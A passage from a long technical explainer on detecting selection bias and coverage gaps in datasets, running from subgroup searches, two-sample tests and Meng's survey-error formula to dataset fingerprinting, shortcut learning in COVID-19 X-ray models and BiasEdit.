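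The search saves work because adding a condition to a pattern never increases the number of matching records. If a dataset has too few young men, it also has too few young men in cities. The search therefore reports only the maximal uncovered patterns, which have too few records but would have enough if any one condition were dropped. With a minimum of 30 records, the dataset of young women and old men has two such patterns, "young men" and "old women".

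Asudeh and colleagues wrote three algorithms that use this fact:

- **Pattern-Breaker** starts with the most general pattern and adds conditions. It abandons a branch as soon as the count falls below the minimum, so it is slow when most patterns have enough records.
- **Pattern-Combiner** starts with the most specific patterns and merges them, adding up their counts. It abandons a branch once the count reaches the minimum, so it is slow when most patterns have too few records.
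- **DeepDiver** adds conditions until it finds a pattern with too few records, then removes conditions until it reaches a maximal one. It can then skip every more specific pattern, which must also have too few records, and every more general one, which must have enough.

No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can itself grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

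The researchers tried the search on 6,889 people in the COMPAS data, using sex, age group, race and marital status, and required at least ten records for each value or combination of values. Each value on its own, such as "widowed", had enough records, but the search found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined only two attributes. The data included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended several times.

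To see whether such gaps matter, the team trained a decision tree to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, it was right less than half the time. Its accuracy for the 20 women improved as the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40. Accuracy on the whole test set stayed at 76% throughout, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed the problem. Each of the 20 women changes the accuracy for that group by 5 percentage points, so exactly where the gains slow is uncertain.

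Users still have to decide which gaps are important. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns when the minimum was set at 50 matching records per pattern. Fewer than 40 of these patterns had two conditions, and only one had a single condition. Some gaps are harmless because hardly anyone fits the description, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. For the rest, the researchers provide an algorithm to choose a small set of new records to collect, since one record can help fill several gaps.

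A dataset can have selection bias without a gap in coverage, and a fair sample can have a gap by chance. The health survey's 200 rural records easily exceed a minimum of 30, even if rural people were only a quarter as likely to be included. If a group makes up 0.3% of a population, a fair sample of 1,000 has a 5% chance of including none of its members ($0.997^{1000} = 0.05$). Population shares are needed to tell whether the data collection missed a group or the group is simply rare.

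### The largest mismatch in any subgroup

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) combines a search over patterns with a reference population. The method measures the difference between each subgroup's share of the dataset and its share of the reference, and reports the largest difference. In the example of the young women and old men, this is 0.25, because each combination of age and sex is 25 percentage points too common or too rare. Since the method identifies a specific subgroup, the analyst can also use the result to decide whom to recruit.

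Searching many subgroups increases the risk of finding a large difference by chance. With $d$ yes-or-no attributes and $N$ records in the smaller of the two datasets, the researchers prove that the true maximum exceeds the measured one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. The number of records needed grows only in proportion to $d$, whereas for total variation distance it can grow exponentially. But the guarantee is loose. With ten attributes and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 44 percentage points for 1,000 records and 4.4 points for 100,000. Actual errors will usually be smaller, but a reference survey of ordinary size can't guarantee much about small subgroups.

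### Training a classifier to recognize the dataset

The same researchers show that finding the most mismatched subgroup is equivalent to finding the simple rule that best separates the dataset from the reference. A more flexible classifier can look for any kind of difference, including differences in continuous variables and images. This turns it into a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two datasets come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) still described the idea as relatively unexplored. It works as follows:

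1. Combine equal numbers of records from the dataset and the reference, and label each record with its source.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to predict the source.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Compare the result with 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

If the two sources have the same distribution, accuracy on $m$ held-out records varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 records. Analysts can also shuffle the source labels many times and see how often the accuracy is at least as high as the one observed. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used 60 to 80 shuffles.

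Suppose an analyst compares the health survey with a reference sample that is half urban and half rural, and the only variable is where people live. The most accurate classifier labels every city resident "survey" and every rural resident "reference". It correctly labels 80% of the survey records and 50% of the reference records, for an accuracy of 65%. In general, the best possible accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TVD})/2$.

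The classifier's estimated probabilities are more informative than its accuracy. Let $c(x)$ be the probability an ideal classifier gives that a record with features $x$ comes from the dataset. With equal numbers from each source, the selection formula gives

$$\frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)} = \frac{p(x \mid S=1)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(S=1 \mid x)}{P(S=1)}$$

The odds are therefore proportional to the selection probability. In the health survey they are $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for city residents and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for rural ones, so rural residents were a quarter as likely to be included. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds a test on these odds instead of on accuracy.

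### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two datasets without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026), which uses MMD to measure how far new designs for materials are from a model's training data, gives the standard formula:

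$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w, w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z, w)]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are random records from the dataset, and $w$ and $w'$ are random records from the reference. A common kernel is $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 when two records are identical and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart. The formula adds the average similarity within the dataset to the average similarity within the reference, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the two distributions are the same, the result is zero.

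For the health survey, we can code city residents as 0 and rural residents as 1, and set $\sigma = 1$. Two city residents or two rural residents then have a similarity of 1, while a city resident and a rural resident have a similarity of 0.607. The average similarity is 0.874 within the survey, 0.803 within the reference and 0.803 between them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.07. Shuffling the source labels shows whether a value this large could be due to chance. MMD can also detect that the dataset of young women and old men is missing combinations of age and sex, which tests of one variable at a time do not detect.

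*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compared MMD with tests that examine one variable at a time. Some of its comparisons removed images of certain classes from a sample of 1,000, which directly simulates selection. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, MMD detected the change in 60% of comparisons, while the one-variable tests detected it in at most 27%. On the more complex photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 27% and at most 13%. With only 15 comparisons per dataset, these percentages are rough, but even MMD missed most of the changes in the photographs.

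For images and text, the result also depends on how software converts each record into numbers. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same files. If a representation discards the backgrounds of photographs, a test that uses that representation cannot detect that every photograph was taken indoors.

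### What a result near chance leaves open

If a classifier's accuracy is close to 50%, or MMD is close to zero, the test has found no difference in the recorded variables at that sample size, but a difference may still exist. For example, a logistic regression with one term for sex and one for age would do no better than chance at separating the 500 young women and 500 old men from their population, because the averages of both variables match the population's. A decision tree could reach 75% accuracy on the same data.

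The sample may also be too small to reveal a difference. If the dataset is 55% urban and the reference 50%, even the best classifier has an expected accuracy of only 52.5%. With 1,000 held-out records, a test at the usual 5% significance level would miss this difference slightly more than half the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that classifier tests are a poor choice for small datasets because they use only part of the data to calculate the result.

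A larger sample doesn't help if selection depends on something the reference lacks. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people with diabetes are half as likely as others to join a survey, and that diabetes is equally common in the city and the countryside. The survey will still have the right mix of city and rural residents, so a classifier that compares it with a census that records where people live but not their health will perform at chance. MMD has the same limitation, because both tests compare $p(x \mid S=1)$ with $p(x)$, and their ratio depends only on $P(S=1 \mid x)$, which averages over the outcome.

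With very large datasets, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Given a million held-out records, a classifier's accuracy of 50.2% is four standard deviations above chance, although it may reflect a difference of only 0.4 percentage points in the share of rural residents. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) points out that a model can work well on data that differ somewhat from its training data, so it is often more useful to ask how large the difference is.

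### How a small correlation becomes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far selection shifts an average. Suppose a population has $N$ members and a fraction $f$ of them are in the dataset. Each member has an outcome $y$ and a selection indicator $S$. The dataset's average is the population average of $Sy$ divided by the population average of $S$, which is $f$. Subtracting the population's average outcome gives

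$$\bar y_{\text{dataset}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Sy]}{f} - \mathbb{E}[y] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Sy] - f\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{f} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because $S$ is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The error is therefore

$$\bar y_{\text{dataset}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

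where $\rho$ is the correlation between inclusion and outcome across the whole population, and $\sigma$ is the outcome's standard deviation. This holds for any dataset, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct.

Take a yes-or-no question to which half the population would answer yes, so $\sigma = 0.5$. If a survey reaches one person in 1,000 and the correlation is 0.005, the error is

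$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.999}{0.001}} \times 0.5 = 0.079$$

The survey would report 57.9% instead of 50%. A random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which equals 0.079 when $n$ is 40. In a country with 255 million adults, 255,000 responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 40 people.

Here, a correlation of 0.005 means that people who would answer yes are 38% more likely to take part than people who would answer no (0.116% compared with 0.084%). The correlation is small despite this difference because almost nobody in either group takes part. With these settings, it could not exceed 0.032 even if every participant answered yes. In a survey a tenth of the size, the same 38% difference would produce the same error, but the correlation would be only 0.0016. Correlations from surveys that reach different shares of a population are therefore not directly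 comparable.

Random sampling works because it makes the correlation tiny, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 255 million adults that is 0.00006, about one-eightieth of the value in the example. The usual margin of error assumes a correlation of this size.

Meng used a survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate that the correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

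Nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has $S = 1$. The calculation also requires the true average, which for an election poll is revealed by the election result. Meng suggests using the correlations from past elections to judge how wrong future polls might be.

### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* applied the formula to the Facebook survey described earlier and to two others. The benchmark was the count of first doses by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The last column of the table is calculated from the errors and the CDC's figure of 53%.

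| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 | Random sample with a similar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points | 13 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | 140 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while those of the two large surveys almost always missed it. For the Facebook survey, a 17-point error implies a correlation of about 0.011, though some of this may come from people misreporting their vaccinations.

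Comparing group shares with the population would have revealed part of the problem. People with no more than a high-school education make up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey, even after its usual weighting, which ignored education. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. In the Household Pulse, their share was only 14% before weighting. Its weights raised this to the correct 39% and also adjusted for race, age and sex, but the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. The researchers suggest that political views and rural residence may explain some of the remaining error, because neither large survey adjusted for them.

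Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos recruited the Axios-Ipsos panel by mail from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to panelists who had none. When the researchers reweighted one round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mostly did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. But a small sample does not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the CDC's figure.

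Comparisons within a biased survey can also be wrong. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the CDC's (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the overall error had grown. Both large surveys also exaggerated how quickly vaccination was increasing.

### Simulating the cases that should be there

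When no reference data exist, engineers may still know what a dataset ought to include. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, simulate those cases and use a model trained on the dataset to check which of them are outliers. This reverses the usual form of outlier detection, and it can reveal cases missing from the dataset because the simulations provide records to score.

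One experiment used 50,000 hand-drawn circles and squares from Google's *Quick, Draw!* collection. The researchers decided that a good dataset should include shapes of many sizes and brightness levels at every position on the canvas, but the real drawings were mostly large, bright and centered. They trained neural networks on these drawings to tell circles from squares, then ran the networks on 10,000 simulated shapes that covered the whole intended range. They treated low confidence on a simulated shape as a sign that the dataset lacked shapes like it.

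Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so most of the scores were close to 1. To spread them out, the researchers divided the network's raw scores by a number $T$, called the temperature. If the raw scores for "circle" and "square" differ by $g$, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

With $T = 1$, gaps of 8 and 4 give confidences of 0.9997 and 0.98. With $T = 4$, they give 0.88 and 0.73. When there are only two kinds of shape, raising $T$ doesn't change which images the network is more confident about, but it makes the differences in confidence easier to analyze.

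The researchers could check the results by measuring the real drawings directly. The two best networks had an AUROC of about 0.85 for distinguishing the kinds of simulated shapes that the dataset contained from those it lacked. The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides a score among its inputs, to estimate which sizes, positions and brightness levels were missing. These estimates were close to the real ranges for position but less accurate for brightness.

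The method depends on realistic simulations. Otherwise a network may have low confidence on a simulated image just because the image looks artificial. Simple shapes are easy to draw, but a simulator for street scenes would have to produce convincing pedestrians, weather and traffic. The method will also miss some gaps in the training data. For example, a network trained without small circles may still classify them with high confidence because they look like other circles.

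The method also checks only whether a kind of case appears in a dataset, not how often. The health survey would pass, since it includes both city and rural residents. The method also can't find a gap that nobody thought to simulate. Parthasarathy and Johansson accept this limitation in exchange for a fast check of the whole dataset.

### Checks on AI training data

Much recent work on these comparisons concerns AI training data, partly because of the European Union's AI Act. Němeček and colleagues observe that the Act calls for checking training data for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) presents a software toolkit that searches data tables for biased subgroups, including those that appear only when attributes are combined.

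Photographs are harder to check because they are rarely labelled with the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in them. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) describes an audit for collections of faces that uses software to label most of the images and needs people to label only 100 to 1,000. It runs three statistical tests and takes the majority result. The audit is designed to avoid false alarms, so it tends to pass datasets that a stricter test would fail. It also tests whether groups are equally represented, but this detects selection bias only if the groups are equally common in the target population.

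No census exists of the questions people might ask a language model, so developers have to choose a target distribution themselves. *CaDO* (2026), which covers training data for reasoning about cause and effect, compares each question type's share of the dataset with its share of the target distribution. It reports a "coverage gap" when a type's share of the dataset is far below its target share, even if every example is correct. Other researchers train classifiers to tell text collections apart, but this compares the collections with each other rather than with a population.

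### Flawed references

A reference sample can have selection bias of its own. Let $R$ be 1 if a person is in the reference and 0 if not. The odds from an ideal classifier are then proportional to

$$\frac{P(S=1 \mid x)}{P(R=1 \mid x)}$$

If both sources underrepresent the same groups to the same degree, this ratio is constant and the test cannot detect the bias. Suppose the analyst compares the health survey with an online panel in which rural residents are also a quarter as likely as urban residents to take part. Both samples will be 80% urban, and the classifier will do no better than chance at telling them apart.

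Even an official reference source can be biased. The US Census Bureau drew households for its Household Pulse survey at random from its address file, but it could contact only the roughly 81% for which it had a cell phone number or email address, and many of those didn't respond. Anyone who used the survey to check another dataset's vaccination rate would have compared it with a figure that was off by 14 percentage points.

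Reference data also go out of date. Hadfield and Konya used figures on religion from 2010, and they warn that several countries have become much less religious since then. A new survey that represented such a country perfectly would appear to have too few religious people.

If the reference is uncertain, researchers can test how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The vaccination researchers repeated their analysis with the CDC's figures 5% and 10% higher and lower. If the true rate in May had been 10% higher than reported, it would have been 58% instead of 53%, and the Facebook survey's 70% would still have been about 12 points too high.

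Differences in how two sources record information can also look like selection. If a dataset rounds everyone's age to the nearest five years and the reference doesn't, a classifier can identify the source of about 90% of the records from age alone, even if the people are the same. Analysts therefore need to put both sources in the same format before testing and check which variables the classifier relied on.

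## Using trained models to expose differences between data sources

No census exists for photographs or web pages, so a two-sample test of such data often lacks a reference population. Researchers can still compare several datasets that were all meant to represent the same population. If a model can tell the datasets apart, they cannot all be fair samples of that population. Researchers can also train a model on some sources and test it on another to see whether what it learned still holds.

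### Naming the dataset

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 12 image collections used for object recognition research, trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each, and had it name the source of new images. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

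Some of this success came from the collections' different purposes, since some contained whole scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars, cropped from images in five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe had many partly hidden cars.

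*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) compared three datasets that were much larger and supposedly more diverse. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp both contain captioned images from across the web. A neural network trained on a million images from each dataset correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

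Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a set of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. This suggests the network was detecting differences in how the images were collected.

A control experiment supports that reading. Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorize the training set perfectly when it contained few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new images, because random samples of the same collection have no systematic differences to learn.

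### Content or file format?

A classifier can tell two datasets apart even if their data were selected in the same way, as in the earlier example of a dataset that rounds people's ages. With images, it might rely on how each dataset stores its files rather than on what the images show.

Liu and He tried to rule out such technical cues by blurring the images, adding noise, changing their colors or shrinking them. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 68.4%. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these changes left an important cue in place. Image sizes differ between the datasets, and resizing every image to a common size leaves faint traces of its original size. In their experiments, networks could identify the dataset well even when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

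They then used DINOv2, a network trained to describe an image the same way however it is cropped or resized. They used these descriptions to sort the images into as many clusters as there were datasets. The match between clusters and datasets was close to chance, so they concluded that classifiers make the datasets' content seem much more different than it is.

This conclusion may go too far, because clustering can miss large differences in content. Suppose two datasets are each half dogs and half cats, but every photograph in the first was taken indoors and every one in the second outdoors. If the clusters separate dogs from cats, each will contain equal numbers of images from the two datasets. Matching clusters to datasets will then be no more accurate than chance, even though a person could always identify an image's source from its background.

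### Web text and the models trained on it

Trained models can also tell text datasets apart. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which were all built from Common Crawl with similar filters. A small language model trained to identify which dataset a text came from was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, it reached about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

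To find out what the model relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb texts and trained it again.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten by an AI model told to keep the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten with no instruction about format | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
| Original wording with line breaks, lists and similar formatting removed | 72.4% |
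| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting explains much of the signature, and some of that formatting comes from software. For example, the program that extracted the text for DCLM, another dataset in the study, often put blank lines between sentences. But the accuracy that remains after formatting is removed shows that the datasets also differ in vocabulary and content. Selection can cause these differences, as with FineWeb-Edu, whose filter favors educational pages.

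Text generated by a language model carries nearly the same signature as the model's training data. Mansour and Heckel had three language models each generate 8,192 texts from a single starting token. Each model had been trained on a different one of these datasets. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of the original texts.

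Outsiders can learn something about a model's training data without seeing it, by classifying the model's output. Mansour and Heckel used this method to estimate the mix of sources behind two models, and came close to the true shares for most sources. When a model had not been trained on scientific papers or on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the classifier assigned almost none of its output to them. However, it confused C4 with the rest of Common Crawl, from which C4 comes.

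More recent work has found signatures in what people write to chatbots. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), classifiers used only the users' text, with markers specific to each dataset removed, to tell pairs of conversation datasets apart. They were 62.8% to 86.8% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. A developer who studies only one of these datasets may therefore get a misleading picture of how people use chatbots in general.

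### Which dataset is closer to the population?

High accuracy shows that two datasets differ, but not which is closer to the target population. Suppose survey A is 80% urban and survey B is 50% urban, so the best classifier identifies the source of a record correctly 65% of the time, as in the earlier comparison with a reference sample. Survey A has the wrong mix if the population is 50% urban, survey B has the wrong mix if it is 80% urban, and both are equally far off if it is 65% urban. The accuracy is 65% in all three cases because it depends only on the two surveys.

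The accuracy does give a minimum for how wrong the worse dataset must be. An accuracy of $a$ on equal numbers of records from each source means that the total variation distance between the sources is at least $2a - 1$. If both sources lay closer to the population than half that distance, they would be too close to each other. At least one of them must therefore satisfy

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\text{dataset}, \text{population}) \ge a - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

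For surveys A and B, the minimum is 0.15. For C4 and FineWeb, the 72.4% accuracy without formatting gives a minimum of about 0.22. At least one of the two datasets therefore differs by at least that much from any target population of web text a developer might choose, if its formatting is removed in the same way.

Low accuracy in telling two datasets apart does not show that they are unbiased, because both can share the same bias, just as a survey and its reference sample can. Torralba and Efros recognized that truly measuring a dataset's bias would require comparing it with the whole visual world. That comparison would need another dataset, which could also be biased.

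The classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of how serious selection has been. If only one dataset has blank lines between sentences, accuracy could be close to 100% with no selection at all. But if one dataset takes 70% of its pages from news sites and 30% from forums, and the other does the reverse, even the best possible classifier can't exceed 70%. Mansour and Heckel note as a basic limitation of the method that datasets with the same sources in different proportions are hard to tell apart.

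### Testing on a source left out of training

The second procedure checks whether a difference between sources harms a model. Usually, a developer trains the model on all sources but one, tests it on the source left out, and compares the result with its performance on held-back data from the training sources.

In a stricter test, Torralba and Efros trained each model on one dataset and tested it on five others. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. For cars, the average score was 53.4% on new images from the training dataset and 27.5% on the other datasets. The score of the model trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the score of the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

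Caltech-101 looked like the best of the six datasets when each model was tested on its own dataset, mainly because its images were easy. Hard test images can have the opposite effect. A model trained to recognize people in PASCAL VOC scored higher on the other datasets (27.1%) than on its own (20.7%), so a dataset isn't necessarily representative just because a model trained on it scores no lower elsewhere.

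Selection bias can also affect the images without the object. A car dataset includes a selection of things that aren't cars, and it may leave out the ones most easily mistaken for cars. When Torralba and Efros added images without the object from the other datasets to the tests, performance fell by about 20% for three of the six datasets.

Language models show a milder version of the same problem. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on equal amounts of text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On RefinedWeb, a model trained on C4 scored 46.1, one trained on RefinedWeb scored 35.1, and one trained on a mixture of all seven datasets in the study scored 37.4. The mixture also did better than any single dataset on two outside benchmarks, which is some evidence that combining sources brings the training data closer to text in general.

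### COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published large collections with both infected and uninfected patients, so the X-rays of the two groups often came from different places. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) tested such models using 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The second set dated from before the pandemic, so any later change in how hospitals took or stored X-rays could help a model tell the two sets apart.

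Suppose hospital A supplies 500 X-rays of infected patients, hospital B supplies 500 of uninfected ones, and A's machine takes sharper pictures. The rule "sharp means infected" is right for all 1,000 images. It is also right for every image in a randomly held-out test set, because a random split preserves the link between hospital and diagnosis. At a third hospital, where the machine also takes sharp pictures but only 10% of patients are infected, the rule labels everyone as infected and is right 10% of the time.

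This is an extreme form of selection bias. Uninfected patients at hospital A and infected patients at hospital B had no chance of being included, so hospital and disease are perfectly associated in the dataset, even if they are unrelated in the population.

Real models behaved similarly. In 2021, the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science reported that its researchers had examined several published COVID-19 models and found that they relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection with it. According to the study of 655 COVID-19 X-rays, the Allen School team, DeGrave and colleagues, traced the shortcuts using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's prediction, and generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic artificial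 images. For most X-rays, the models relied on areas outside the lungs. The 655-X-ray study also cites other researchers who trained a model on public X-rays and saw its performance drop on private ones.

Developers can also search for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of them can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, though those datasets might contain other kinds of shortcuts.

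A similar check needs no special detector. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes tests on object-recognition benchmarks in which classifiers were given only small patches of each image that showed nothing recognizable. They still identified the object more often than chance, because images of the same object shared a background or lighting. A model that could still diagnose COVID-19 from X-rays with the lungs cropped out would also be using a shortcut.

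Testing a model on data from another hospital can expose a shortcut that depends on the original hospitals, but it can't reveal people whom every hospital leaves out. If rural patients rarely reach any of the hospitals, a model can do equally well at all of them and still fail in rural areas. A drop in performance doesn't prove selection bias either, since the new hospital may have different equipment or sicker patients.

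### Searching for groups with high error

A developer can look for groups within the test data on which a model makes unusually many mistakes, instead of comparing sources. Ravishankar and colleagues searched the COMPAS data for the group whose arrests a model overestimated most. Images seldom come with recorded attributes, so a method called B2T looks for keywords that describe the images a model gets wrong.

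A model trained to tell young faces from old ones might mostly learn to recognize gender if nearly all the young people in its training photographs are women and nearly all the old people are men. If the test set has 980 faces that fit this pattern, with an error rate of 1%, and 20 young men and old women, with an error rate of 80%, the model makes roughly 26 mistakes. Sixteen of them involve the young men and old women, so a search for what the mistakes have in common will probably find that group. If the test set has no young men or old women, the model makes about 10 mistakes in 1,000, and the search can report only what those 10 faces happen to share.

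*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in B2T on a dataset of faces with the same pattern. When 5% of the training images were counterexamples, B2T's top keywords were "man" for the young faces and "woman" for the old ones, which identified the problem. With 1%, it found "man" for the young faces but "hat" for the old ones. With none, its top keywords were "glasses" and "jugglings".

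### Creating the missing counterexamples

Seo and colleagues propose BiasEdit, a method meant to work even when the training data contain no counterexamples. It looks for suspicious associations in the dataset itself instead of in a model's mistakes, then creates images that break them.

First, a model that can describe images lists keywords for each photograph, such as "woman", "tie" or "glasses". For each class $c$ and keyword $a$, BiasEdit checks whether the class is more common among images with the keyword than in the dataset as a whole. Among the keywords that pass, it chooses the one with the highest mutual information,

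$$\mathrm{MI}(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a)$$

where $Z_c$ records whether an image belongs to the class, $W_a$ records whether it has the keyword, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is therefore the amount by which knowing the keyword reduces uncertainty about the class.

Both conditions are necessary. In a dataset of 500 young women and 500 old men, the keyword "woman" removes all uncertainty about age, so it provides 1 bit of information. If snow appears in only one photograph, and that photograph shows a young woman, "snow" also meets the first condition but provides only about 0.001 bits. On the real face dataset, the first condition alone selected "snacks" for young people and "brazil" for old people. Mutual information alone selected "man" for both classes. Together, they selected "woman" for young people and "man" for old people.

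An image-editing model then changes either the suspicious attribute or the class. For example, it might turn a young woman into a young man or an old woman. BiasEdit adds the edited images to the original dataset, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the combined set.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets, after removing every counterexample to the false association in each. The association is between digit and color in Colored MNIST, age and gender in BFFHQ, species and fur color in Dogs & Cats, and bird type and background in Waterbirds.

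| Dataset | Counterexamples, ordinary training | Counterexamples, BiasEdit | Typical images, ordinary training | Typical images, BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.6% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| BFFHQ | 38.0% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.5% |

A developer whose test data came from the same source as the training data would see only the accuracy on typical images and conclude that ordinary training worked better on all four datasets. BiasEdit had a higher average accuracy across typical images and counterexamples than all eight alternatives on every dataset. On Waterbirds, one alternative did better on counterexamples (63.1%), but its accuracy on typical images was only 48.4%.

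Most of the gains remained when the researchers cut the edited dataset back to its original size, so more data alone does not explain them. Editing real photographs worked much better than generating new ones from text descriptions, probably because an edited image keeps details such as pose and camera angle.

Results on ordinary web images were weaker. On LAION photographs of doctors and nurses, BiasEdit identified the associations of doctors with men and nurses with women. Accuracy on counterexamples rose from 44.0% to 53.1%, but accuracy on typical images fell from 92.4% to 88.3%, so the average improved by only 2.5 percentage points.

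BiasEdit also can't distinguish false associations from real ones. In a dataset of young and old faces, "wrinkles" might have high mutual information with age because skin does wrinkle as people get older. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which associations a model should ignore. The edited images depend on what the editing model learned from its own training data, and they don't show how common the people they depict are in the population.

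BiasEdit can detect a missing combination, such as young men, only because young people and men both appear in the dataset. If nobody in the photographs uses a wheelchair, the keyword "wheelchair" never appears, so BiasEdit finds no association involving it and doesn't create the missing images.

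## Sampling the excluded and bounding the remaining error

The most direct way to learn about cases missing from a dataset is to collect some of them. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally reject, and a survey team can visit a few of the people who ignored its letters. If they choose these people at random, a small sample can represent everyone who was left out. When analysts can't collect such a sample, they can still calculate how large the error might be.

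### Lending to 100 rejected applicants

In the earlier loan example, the bank accepted 850 of 2,000 applicants, and 105 of them defaulted. Its records showed a default rate of 12.4%, although 37.5% of all applicants would have defaulted. Suppose the bank had also drawn 100 names at random from the 1,150 rejected applicants and lent to them, and 56 had defaulted. Each of the 100 represents 11.5 rejected applicants, so the estimated default rate among all applicants is

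$$\frac{105 + 11.5 \times 56}{2{,}000} = 37.5\%$$

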